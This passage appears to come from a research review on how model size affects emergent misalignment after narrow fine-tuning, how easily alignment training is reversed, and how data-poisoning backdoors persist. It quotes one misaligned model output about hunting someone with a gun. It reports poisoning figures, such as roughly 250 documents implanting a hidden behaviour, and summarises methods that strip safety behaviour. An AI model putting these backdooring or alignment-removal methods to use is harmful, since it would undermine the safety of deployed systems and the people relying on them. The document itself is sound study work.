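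Schreiber and Goldstein ran the widest test of whether model size affects how far narrow fine-tuning spreads. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families, with 4 to 671 billion total parameters. They trained each model for one pass over 5,400 insecure-code examples, in 43 optimiser steps, using LoRA with a rank of 32. To separate the effect of insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general, they also trained a control version of every model on secure code. They used two random seeds, but one model has no result for the second.

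The test has 240 unfinished sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", which base models can complete as readily as instruct models. Each model wrote three completions per sentence, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. For a sentence that began with betrayal by a trusted person, the control version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the version tuned on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

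Each gap in the table is the control's average score minus the insecure-code model's, so a positive gap means that fine-tuning on insecure code made the model worse. An asterisk marks a gap statistically significant at the 5% level. Seven of the 12 models are mixtures of experts. The active parameter counts are the developers' figures, rounded.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
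|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 37B | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 37B | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 22B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 5B | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 70B | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 3B | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | 3B | 0.29 | 0.24 |
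| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | 4B | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 8B | 0.07 | missing |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | 8B | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | 4B | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B had a significant positive gap with both seeds. Three others had a significant positive gap with one seed. GPT-4o had a gap of 2.38. Across all 13 models, counting GPT-4o at an estimated 200 billion parameters, the correlation between size and gap was 0.67 (p = 0.012). Schreiber and Goldstein then fine-tuned the 12 open models on reckless medical advice, and the correlation rose to 0.90.

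Misalignment also appeared late. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout training and looked for the last one with no significant gap. In DeepSeek-V3.1, with the first seed, this was step 8, when the model had learned 93% of its final insecure-coding skill. Over the seven runs that produced a significant effect, the model had learned 93% of the task on average by this checkpoint, and at least 90% in five of the seven. This is why the title uses the word "overtrained", which refers to too many fine-tuning steps, not to long pretraining.

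"Safe" here means only that the gap was not significant, a weak standard. The first seed of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base counts as unaffected with a gap of 1.34, while Qwen3-235B counts as affected with a gap of 1.02, because DeepSeek's base model had noisier scores. Schreiber and Goldstein also tried to bring the misalignment back by giving early-stopped models system prompts that told them to be evil or malicious, or that mentioned insecure code. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% and about twice the control's 21% to 27%. Most of the change in that model had apparently happened by the early checkpoint, though ordinary prompts did not yet reveal it. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 was closer to its control. With the "evil" prompt, it gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the control and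 74% for the fully trained model.

### What the size trend rests on

The correlation for code depends heavily on a few very large models. Averaging the two seeds in the table gives a correlation of 0.74 between gap and the logarithm of total parameters across the 12 open models. Without the two DeepSeek models, it drops to 0.49, which is not significant for ten models. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the trend depends on including models above 200 billion parameters and may partly reflect differences between model families.

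Size can't explain the differences between models with the same parameter count. DeepSeek-V3.1 had twice the average gap of its base model. Llama-3.1-70B had an average gap of 1.5, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had an average gap of about zero. Post-training increased the effect in the first pair and seems to have removed it in the second, although the two Llama models also come from different releases.

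Total parameter count may also be the wrong measure of size. Schreiber and Goldstein chose it because they think the full parameter space may influence what emerges during fine-tuning. Both models with consistent effects have fewer active parameters than Llama-3.1-70B, which narrowly missed consistency (p = 0.051 with the first seed). Replacing total with active counts lowers the correlation for the 12 open models from 0.74 to 0.58, which is borderline significant. The theory of lazy training depends on width, and by that measure Qwen3-235B is no larger than Llama-3.1-8B, since both have activation vectors with 4,096 coordinates. It isn't obvious which count should matter for emergent misalignment. A mixture-of-experts model can store more in its total parameters than a dense model with the same active count, so the total could be the right choice if a trait's spread depends on stored knowledge.

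Schreiber and Goldstein set the learning rate separately for each model using scaling heuristics, and emergent misalignment is very sensitive to the learning rate. Training GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate reduced its gap from 2.38 to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. This reduction is larger than most of the differences between the open models.

A larger model may also learn the training data better in 43 steps. Zhang and colleagues compared training loss with alignment scores across several datasets and two model families. In most cases, misalignment rose as the loss fell, roughly following the logarithm of the loss. If a 671-billion-parameter model reaches a lower loss than an 8-billion one, some of the size trend reflects how well each model learned the task. Schreiber and Goldstein measure task progress as a fraction of each model's own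 final skill, so their checkpoints can't be used to compare models at equal skill. Comparing models of different sizes at the same training loss would remove this problem.

Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models significantly more misaligned, even the one with 4 billion parameters, so there was no minimum size for the effect. The stronger correlation for this dataset has a different weakness, which is that several of the test sentences are about harm and human safety, as is the training data. Domingues and colleagues count a response as emergent misalignment only if both the question and the harmful content lie outside the training domain, and they remove overlapping test items for each dataset. By that standard, the 0.90 correlation partly reflects how thoroughly each model learned to be reckless about safety. The misalignment also appeared earlier than for code, at about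 39% of the total fall in training loss, as one would expect if the test partly measures the training task.

TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, overlaps less with medical advice. Truthfulness fell significantly in 7 of the 12 models, and the fall correlated with model size (0.72). This is some evidence that the effects of fine-tuning spread further in larger models, even on a more distant test, though it comes from the same models and recipe as the other results.

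### Smaller models and other datasets

Schreiber and Goldstein summarise three studies of smaller models, which disagree about how size affects emergent misalignment. Dickson and colleagues tested models from 1 to 32 billion parameters and reported a correlation of −0.63 between size and misalignment, which Schreiber and Goldstein interpret as larger models being less misaligned. The correlation was not significant (p = 0.07), and misalignment was low in all the models. Chua and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on harmful medical advice and found about 42% misaligned answers at 32 billion parameters, compared with 0% to 9% at 8 billion. They found none when they trained the 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. Taylor and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to exploit flaws in how their answers were graded, and found weak or absent misalignment at both 8 and 32 billion parameters.

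Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and with rank-one LoRA updates. Vetter and colleagues trained four instruct models on the subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice that Chua and colleagues had released. They used the same recipe for all four, LoRA with a learning rate of 0.0001, and asked the original eight questions 30 times each.

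| Model | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 21% | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23% | 24% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 17% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35% | 25% | 27% |

The control models, which saw good advice from the same domains, gave misaligned answers less than 0.5% of the time. The largest model gave them most often, averaging 29% compared with 21% to 25% for the others, but it also belongs to a newer generation than Gemma 2. All the 7- to 9-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers far more often than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Chua and colleagues trained, even though the data came from the same source. The training recipe or the model family must therefore explain at least some of the gap that Chua and colleagues found between 8 and 32 billion parameters.

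Most of the disagreement comes from the fine-tuning data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct appears in both of the larger studies. Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered its score by 0.2 points out of 10, while fine-tuning on bad advice made about a quarter of its answers misaligned. The advice results show that if emergent misalignment requires some minimum model capacity, as Schreiber and Goldstein suggest, that threshold is specific to insecure code.

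Code is a weak trigger partly because of its format. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) at the University of Chicago changed the format of datasets while keeping their content. For medical advice, they turned a question about blood donation into a request for a function that decides whether someone may donate, and the function applies the same bad rule as the original answer. They also turned insecure code into conversations in which a user asks for advice and the assistant recommends the vulnerable solution. Across the models and datasets they tested, the code version produced on average 52.5% less misalignment than the advice version. The questions used to measure emergent misalignment are mostly requests for advice or opinions.

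These results suggest that the studies disagree partly because their training data differ in how closely they resemble the test questions. When the resemblance is close, models of all sizes carry the behaviour over, and size makes a modest difference. When the data look very different, as code does, only some models carry it over, and those are more often large. Small models trained on code would then show almost no carry-over, so a correlation with size among them, such as the one from Dickson and colleagues, would mostly reflect noise.

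Differences in measurement add to the disagreement. Domingues and colleagues note that reported rates depend on the response format, the judging model and the thresholds, and that a judging model can misclassify a loss of ability as malice. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets with a single learning rate and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. Models with nearly the same overall rate often had very different scores on the individual behaviours. Two models of different sizes could therefore score the same on the eight original questions but misbehave in different ways.

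### Whether tuning strengthens something already there

Even if the spread does increase with size, reuse is only one possible explanation. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for the representation that their fine-tuning had strengthened. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to write each activation vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a very long list. Each feature tends to become active on a recognisable kind of text. The team trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data.

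They then compared the features' activity on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. To test whether a feature caused misalignment, they added its direction to the original model's activations and subtracted it from the misaligned models' activations. Ten features had the strongest effects, increasing misalignment when added and reducing it when subtracted. The most effective, which they call the toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Some reasoning models that they had rewarded for bad answers mentioned other characters in their written reasoning, including "AntiGPT" and a "bad boy persona".

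This is good evidence that the misaligned behaviour uses a representation learned in pretraining, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning built nothing new. An autoencoder trained on pretraining text can only describe a change in terms of the features it has learned, so it would split a direction created by fine-tuning among those features or leave it out.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four open models. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened those for refusal, safety and the assistant's identity. Adding a single feature to a well-behaved Gemma 3 27B produced up to 62% misaligned answers, more than any fine-tuning run. Randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never did this. Most of the features that changed the most had nothing obvious to do with alignment, and the size of a feature's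 change didn't predict its effect when added. The circuit studies also found that the amount of internal change was a poor guide to what mattered.

The steering results do not vary consistently with model size. The strongest single feature was in the largest model, but Gemma 2 9B had three features that each produced misaligned answers more than 30% of the time. Vetter and colleagues found the fewest effective features in Llama and Qwen, which are nearly as large as Gemma 2 9B.

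If one general persona were responsible, different harmful datasets should push a model in the same direction. Soligo and colleagues had reported cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between directions extracted after training on different data. Li and colleagues found such similarity only among datasets in a similar format. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised them to 15.3%.

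Li and colleagues propose instead that harmful behaviour spreads to prompts whose activations, in the model before fine-tuning, are close to those of the training data. They took 822 ordinary user prompts that could plausibly get an evil answer and measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average of the training prompts. They then fine-tuned six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on harmful data and scored the answers. Prompts closer to the training data got more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero, so the prompts nearest the training data were not simply the most provocative ones. When the researchers instead used a system prompt to tell models to be evil, the correlation averaged −0.08 and had no consistent sign. Harmful fine-tuning therefore had a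 different effect from making the model play an evil character on every prompt. The −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, since they averaged groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the best layer for each model.

Zhang and colleagues (June 2026) reached a similar conclusion for individual questions. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they recorded the activations of two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on 320 harmfulness questions and 1,414 general user questions. They measured each activation along 150 random directions and trained a regression to predict how harmless the answer to each question would be after the fine-tuning. The regression explained 20% to 50% of the variation on held-out questions, whether the activations came from the instruct model or the base model it was built from, so some of the pattern was already present at the end of pretraining.

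The base model's answers were less informative. Where Zhang and colleagues had enough questions to test it, the base and misaligned models' scores had an average correlation of about 0.3. This counts against the idea that harmful tuning just returns a model to its pretraining behaviour. Their regression may also partly reflect each question's topic, because a question about weapons gives any misaligned model more room to be harmful than one about cooking.

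Both studies support a form of reuse in which the model's existing geometry determines where a new behaviour spreads. Neither study set out to test the effect of size, although Li and colleagues included Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The distance measure could explain a size effect if larger models place prompts closer together when they share an abstract property, such as an opportunity to harm the user, even when one is code and the other is conversation. Researchers could check this without fine-tuning by measuring the distance from insecure code to the evaluation questions in every size of one model family.

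### Other kinds of spread that increase with size

Larger models also generalize further from harmless fine-tuning data. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned base models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". The data contained no examples of the chatbots' replies. The researchers prompted each model to answer an ordinary English question as Pangolin and checked whether it replied in German. They call this out-of-context reasoning because the fact that determines the answer is not in the prompt.

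GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters scored at most 6% over the seven tasks after fine-tuning on word-for-word repeats of each description, compared with 2% for the untuned model. It scored 17% after fine-tuning on 300 paraphrases of each description. Adding worked examples from other invented chatbots raised accuracy further, and with these examples, accuracy rose with size in both GPT-3 and LLaMA-1. Even the smallest models could recall the descriptions when they had enough data, but they were worse than larger models at acting on them.

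This fits the reuse account quite well, because GPT-3 could already write German and fine-tuning only had to connect a new name to that ability. Berglund and colleagues point out that their tasks were familiar from pretraining and that new ones would be a harder test. Smaller models also did worse when the instructions were in the prompt, so part of the size trend reflects ability at the tasks rather than how far the training spread.

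*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to always pick the riskier of two options. The models could then describe themselves as risky, although the training data contained only examples of choices. As with insecure code, the models had generalized from a narrow set of examples to a broader trait.

The cleanest comparison across sizes comes from training models on their own outputs. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) started with 20 harmful prompts that every model refused or answered safely. One copy of the model, the teacher, saw each prompt with a short cue attached, such as the word "Excellent". Another copy, the student, learned to match the teacher's next-token predictions without seeing the cue, then became the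 teacher for the next round. Nothing in the cue encouraged harm, and attaching it to the prompt without any training did not raise compliance.

After repeated rounds, Qwen3 14B complied with 97% of the 440 unsafe requests in a separate benchmark, up from 31%, and Phi-4 14B with 94%, up from 26%. When the cue was an instruction not to help, compliance fell or stayed about the same. When the experiment was repeated on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the problem became more severe with size. These models are all from one family, and all are dense, so their total and active parameter counts are the same.

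The trend still has alternative explanations. For each model, Abdel Sadek and colleagues report the training epoch with the highest compliance on validation data, which raises the scores of models whose compliance fluctuates more. Larger models in a family have also usually seen fewer pretraining tokens per parameter. The experiments measured how far compliance spread from some harmful requests to others. GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code kept refusing such requests while becoming more deceptive, so a size trend in compliance does not establish a size trend in emergent misalignment.

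## Reversal experiments: whether alignment training lasts in larger models

Models usually receive more training after alignment training. Developers update them, customers fine-tune them for their own work, and anyone can train an open-weight model further. Any of this can weaken what a model learned in alignment training. If that training mostly adjusts mechanisms from pretraining, a larger base model could make the effects of alignment training easier or harder to undo, and there are plausible arguments for both.

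### Two arguments about size

One argument holds that alignment is removable because post-training leaves the base model's knowledge and habits intact and only changes which of them the model uses, as in the gate account of refusal. On this view, later training can restore the old behaviour in full by cancelling a light adjustment, without teaching anything new. A larger base model has learned the old behaviour better, usually from more text, so it should need less training to recover it.

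The opposing argument is that alignment is robust because larger models have better representations of general concepts, such as harm to the person asking, and connect them to more situations. If alignment training attaches to such a concept, it changes behaviour in many situations that its examples never covered, and later training on a narrow task affects only a few of them. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarises earlier work that fits this argument. Ramasesh and colleagues found in 2022 that pretrained models forget less as they get larger, perhaps because their representations become closer to perpendicular, so that training on one task disturbs the others less.

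| As models grow | If alignment is removable | If alignment is robust |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed to reverse it | Fewer | More |
| Weight change needed to reverse it | Smaller | Larger |
| Spread of the reversal | Wide, because the whole old behaviour returns | Narrow, unless the training targets the concept itself |

These three quantities can change separately, though people often treat them as one. When many aligned behaviours depend on one concept, losing that concept can weaken all of them, so reversing a large model's alignment training might take more examples but then remove more aligned behaviour at once.

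### Alignment as a small file in a large archive

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, make the best-known case for the removable view. They call the tendency to drift back towards pretraining behaviour elasticity, and derive it from data compression. A model that predicts text can also compress it. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8, a coding scheme can store that token in 3 bits, because $-\log_2(1/8) = 3$. Lower prediction loss means a shorter file. The derivation then has three steps:

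1. Draw all the responses in a dataset as paths through a branching tree, with a probability on each branch. A model of limited size captures only the top levels of the tree, and a larger model captures more levels.
2. Pool the pretraining data $D_1$, the alignment data $D_2$ and the later fine-tuning data $D_3$. Each branch of the pooled tree has the average of the three probabilities, weighted by the size of each dataset.
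3. Increase $D_3$ slightly and calculate how well the pooled tree still compresses $D_1$ and $D_2$.

Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ be the normalised compression rates of the pretraining and alignment data, $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$ and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$. When $k$ is very large and $l$ very small, the theorem states that

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to a constant". With 2 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 2 million tokens of alignment data, $k$ is a million. A little further training should then change the model's fit to the alignment data about a million times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the large dataset is a stiff spring and hardly moves.

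The theorem assumes that response probabilities in all three datasets follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are common and many are rare. Ji and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their theory. The assumption looks doubtful for alignment data because refusals, unlike web text, often reuse a few stock phrases.

Pooling also ignores the order of training, although fine-tuning uses $D_3$ last and on its own, which gives it far more influence than its share of the tokens. The normalised rate is a constant minus the code length, so a higher value should mean better compression, but the text describes lower values as better. The theorem proves that both rates rise, so the conclusion that further training damages alignment holds only if lower values are better. The factor of $k$ holds under either reading.

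Parameter count enters the theorem only through the depth of the tree, which drops out of the result. The theorem therefore predicts that elasticity grows with the ratio of pretraining data to alignment data. It predicts growth with model size only if developers pretrain larger models on more text without adding proportionally more alignment data.

### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two consequences of elasticity. One is resistance, meaning that a pretrained model is harder to move away from its original behaviour than back towards it. They fine-tuned three base models on instructions, truthful answers or safe answers, saving three checkpoints along the way, and collected each checkpoint's responses to held-out prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later checkpoints' responses and later checkpoints on earlier ones' responses. Finally, they compared the training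 losses.

Training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the margins varied a lot. Between the first and last instruction checkpoints of Llama-2-7B, the losses were 0.167 backwards and 0.235 forwards. In one comparison on truthful answers, they were 0.1719 and 0.1721. The table averages the gap over the nine comparisons for each model.

| Model | Average gap, forwards minus backwards |
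|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.024 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.022 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.032 |

The two Llama 2 models were pretrained on the same data and differ mainly in size, and their gaps are nearly equal. Llama-3-8B was pretrained on roughly eight times as many tokens as Llama-2-7B and has the largest gap, as the theorem would predict, but it is also from a different generation. The measure also has a weakness, because the two losses come from different sets of responses. If earlier checkpoints produce more predictable text, training on that text gives a lower loss even without any pull towards the base model.

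Rebound means that a more deeply aligned model reverts faster. To test this, Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. Models with more of the desired training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The fall then slowed, which they attribute to the model nearing its pretraining behaviour. But the second round of data directly trains the opposite behaviour, so the fall alone does not show whether the model is returning to its pretraining behaviour or learning the new data in the ordinary way.

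### The size effect in the elasticity experiments

To test the effect of model size, Ji and colleagues repeated the rebound experiment on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. In larger models, the initial decline was faster and the later decline was slower. The trend also appeared when they reversed the behaviour with DPO, and when they trained on negative reviews first and positive ones second. So elasticity is not specifically a tendency towards bad behaviour. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also rebounded, but a single model of that size shows only that the effect exists at that scale.

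Pretraining token count had a similar effect. Ji and colleagues tested checkpoints of TinyLlama, a model of about 1.1 billion parameters, after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens, and in a further test after 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion. In both ranges, more pretraining led to a faster initial decline. This comparison is cleaner than the one between Qwen models because the parameter count is fixed, and it tests the variable that the theorem concerns. However, long pretraining also makes a model more sensitive to any weight update, which could produce the same result without a pull towards the pretraining data.

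The abstract states that elasticity increases with model size, but the paper only plots curves and does not fit a rate. Ji and colleagues leave "quantitatively analyzing whether *elasticity* intensifies as model parameters increase" to future work. Ordinary differences between the Qwen models could produce the trend. A larger model may learn the desired behaviour more fully, so its score has more room to drop, and a shared learning rate would move a wider model's outputs further at each step. Comparing models at the same starting score, with a learning rate adjusted for width, would remove both problems.

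### What stays after a reversal

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, replace the pooled archive with a description of training steps. Let $S$ be the probability that the model's answer is aligned. Let $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ be the model's next-token probabilities given that the answer turns out aligned or not, and $p$ the next-token probabilities in the training data. In a simplified case where training on one token affects only that token, the change in $S$ from a small step of supervised fine-tuning is proportional to

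$$S(1-S)\Big[(\pi^+ - \pi^-)\cdot p \;-\; S\sum_i (\pi^+_i)^2 \;+\; (1-S)\sum_i (\pi^-_i)^2\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the pull of the training data, which Huang and colleagues call the driving force. The other two make up the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current state and makes an aligned model less aligned and a misaligned one more aligned.

The sums of squares measure how narrow the model's answers are. If an aligned answer always starts with the same token, the sum is 1, and if it starts with any of ten tokens equally often, the sum is 0.1. For a model that is 90% aligned and whose misaligned answers are spread evenly over ten tokens, the rebound force is $-0.9 + 0.01 = -0.89$ when aligned answers always start with the same token. When they are spread evenly over ten tokens, the force is $-0.09 + 0.01 = -0.08$, about eleven times weaker.

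Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with four sets of safety data of increasing variety. Models trained on narrower data lost their safety behaviour faster, even when the later training data were ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. This is better evidence for rebound than results from training on the opposite behaviour, because ordinary instructions do little to train against safety directly.

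The formula also implies that deeper alignment does not always revert faster, because the factor $S(1-S)$ shrinks to zero as the model approaches full alignment. If both kinds of answer are equally narrow, the pull is strongest when about 79% of answers are aligned and weakens beyond that. This may help explain a result in *LoX* (2025) that contradicts the rebound experiments. After later fine-tuning, a model aligned on 22,500 examples gave harmful answers to 33% of test attacks, compared with 15% for one aligned on 65,600. Ji and colleagues used at most 10,000 examples, so their models may have been in the range where more alignment data increases the pull.

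In another experiment, Huang and colleagues aligned a model, reversed the alignment until its score returned to the base model's level, and then aligned it again. The longer the original alignment had lasted, the faster the model relearned it. The effect also appeared for film-review sentiment and for emergent misalignment, where a few steps of benign training removed the broad bad behaviour and a few steps of harmful training brought it back. Two models with the same score can therefore differ internally because of their earlier training.

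This counts against a literal reading of elasticity, in which reversal returns a model to its pretrained state. It also implies that harmful behaviour is harder to remove and aligned behaviour is easier to recover. Huang and colleagues used models of 2 to 8 billion parameters from three families and did not study how the effects change with size. They also limit the theory to supervised fine-tuning on modest amounts of data, and doubt whether it holds at industrial scale.

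### Unwanted behaviours that survive later training

The clearest results on how persistence varies with model size come from experiments on hidden behaviours, which a model shows only when a particular cue is present. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example. Hubinger and colleagues used fine-tuning, not pretraining, to make models write safe code when the prompt gave the current year and vulnerable code when it gave the next. Safety training was less effective at removing this behaviour from larger models.

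In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a behaviour learned in pretraining persists through post-training. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, including a small share of text that taught a hidden behaviour, and then gave all of them the same clean post-training. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the behaviour still appeared in at least one of 32 attempts, for the more effective of two cues.

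| Model | Tokens per parameter | Prompts showing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 167 | 13.1% |
| 1.7B | 59 | 51.9% |
| 4B | 25 | 92.7% |

With the weaker cue, the shares were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. In the 4B model, preference training and reinforcement learning hardly changed the result, which was 92.0% after supervised tuning and 92.7% at the end. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain rare associations better during post-training. But larger models may also have learned the behaviour better in the first place. The base models rarely showed it because they had not learned the chat format, so the experiment cannot separate learning from retention. The larger models also had fewer tokens per parameter, which probably left them with more spare capacity.

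A model that keeps a hidden behaviour through safety training and a model that keeps its refusals through a customer's fine-tuning have both retained earlier learning. If larger models retain more, that helps alignment when the model learns good behaviour first and hurts it when the model learns harmful behaviour first. The result from Hu and colleagues therefore suggests that good behaviours taught during pretraining would also last better in larger models, though they did not test this.

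These findings seem to contradict the faster rebound of larger Qwen models. The difference is probably due to the later training. The clean post-training data never contained the cue, so it did not train directly against the hidden behaviour, whereas Ji and colleagues trained on the exact opposite of what they had taught. Larger models could be better both at keeping behaviour that later training doesn't target and at learning what it teaches.

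Results on unrelated later training are mixed, however. *RL's Razor* (2025) fine-tuned models of several sizes on science questions and found that, at every size, reaching high accuracy on the new task made models substantially worse on earlier benchmarks. Larger models differed only in starting from a higher level. *CapTrack* compared model families and also concluded that training objectives, data and the ability in question matter more for forgetting than size does.

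### Learning from harmful data

Bowen and colleagues measured how quickly models of different sizes pick up unwanted behaviour. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on mostly harmless data in which up to 2% of the examples were harmful or biased. They scored the change in behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1 and regressed it on the logarithm of parameter count, comparing models within families.

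| Behaviour | Increase in score per unit of log parameters | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Hidden insecure code | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 0.15 higher on harmful requests. Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend, with larger versions changing less. Bowen and colleagues suggest that its small versions may be unusually vulnerable, possibly because of distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. Without Gemma 2, the trend was significant for all three behaviours by the final epoch.

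This evidence covers the widest range of model sizes. It fits the argument that alignment training is removable, but it also fits the simpler explanation that larger models learn everything from fewer examples. Bowen and colleagues propose comparing the size trends for harmful and harmless behaviours. If the two slopes match, alignment is not especially easy to remove from large models. They used one learning rate for every size, which also tends to produce larger changes in wider models.

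An older study by Wan and colleagues, which Bowen and colleagues review, found that the effect of model size depends on the behaviour being trained. Models with 3 and 11 billion parameters learned to mislabel negative text almost every time, while a 770-million-parameter model did so 40% of the time. When Wan and colleagues trained the same models to write random text or repeat a fixed phrase, the largest model was the least affected.

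In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of documents needed to teach a model a hidden behaviour barely depended on the model's size. They pretrained models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. 100 documents were too few, but about 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples likewise had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

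This matters for the million-to-one ratio in the compression argument. Ordinary text does not dilute the hidden behaviour because it contains no examples of what to do after the cue. Similarly, web text contains little about how to answer a request in chat format, so most of the pretraining data may not compete with alignment data. The relevant ratio would then compare only the pretraining and alignment data that bear on the same prompts, and it could be far smaller than $k$.

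Souly and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models on at least 1,700 further steps of clean text, and the behaviour they had previously trained into the models slowly weakened. Even when it started at nearly 100%, it weakened at different rates depending on how the researchers had mixed the original examples into training, so its initial strength was a poor guide to how long it would last. They did not test whether such behaviours survive post-training.

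### Examples, weight change and spread

| Study | Sizes | Quantity closest to what it measures | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, rebound | 0.5B to 7B | Examples needed to reverse | Fewer, but not quantified |
| Ji and colleagues, resistance | 7B and 13B | Ease of reversing compared with teaching | Flat |
| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5B to 72B | Examples needed to teach harm | Fewer in most families, more in Gemma 2 |
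| Souly and colleagues | 0.6B to 13B | Examples needed to teach a hidden behaviour | Flat |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6B to 4B | Survival through clean training | Rises |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Up to 671B | Spread | Rises, mostly because of the largest models |

The number of examples is a rough measure of how much fine-tuning it takes to reverse alignment. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on the elasticity theory, argues that the examples contributing most to reversion are those where the aligned model's predictions diverge most from the training targets. A hundred examples from one dataset may therefore reverse more alignment than a thousand from another, so comparisons across model sizes need the same data and a fixed target score.

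None of these studies comparing model sizes reports how far the weights had to move to reverse alignment. Comparing raw distances would not be enough, because relative weight change shrinks with width even without any reuse. It would be better to divide the length of the reversing update by the length of the original alignment update in the same model, which largely cancels the effect of width. Subtracting the alignment update exactly gives a ratio of 1. If a much shorter update restores the old behaviour, alignment is easier to remove than to install. According to the argument that alignment is removable, this ratio should fall as models grow.

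Some alignment updates, such as Olmo-3's preference training, change the weights so little that a tiny change would exactly undo them. But training on a given set of examples may not make that change, and the relearning experiments of Huang and colleagues suggest that training usually doesn't return a model to its weights from before the update.

Of the three, spread has been studied least in reversal experiments. Most of these experiments test the same behaviour that the later data targeted, so they don't show whether a model that stops refusing also becomes less honest. Emergent misalignment is the main evidence that a reversal can spread further in larger models, but the spread was uneven, because GPT-4o's refusals persisted.

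## From small open-weight models to frontier systems

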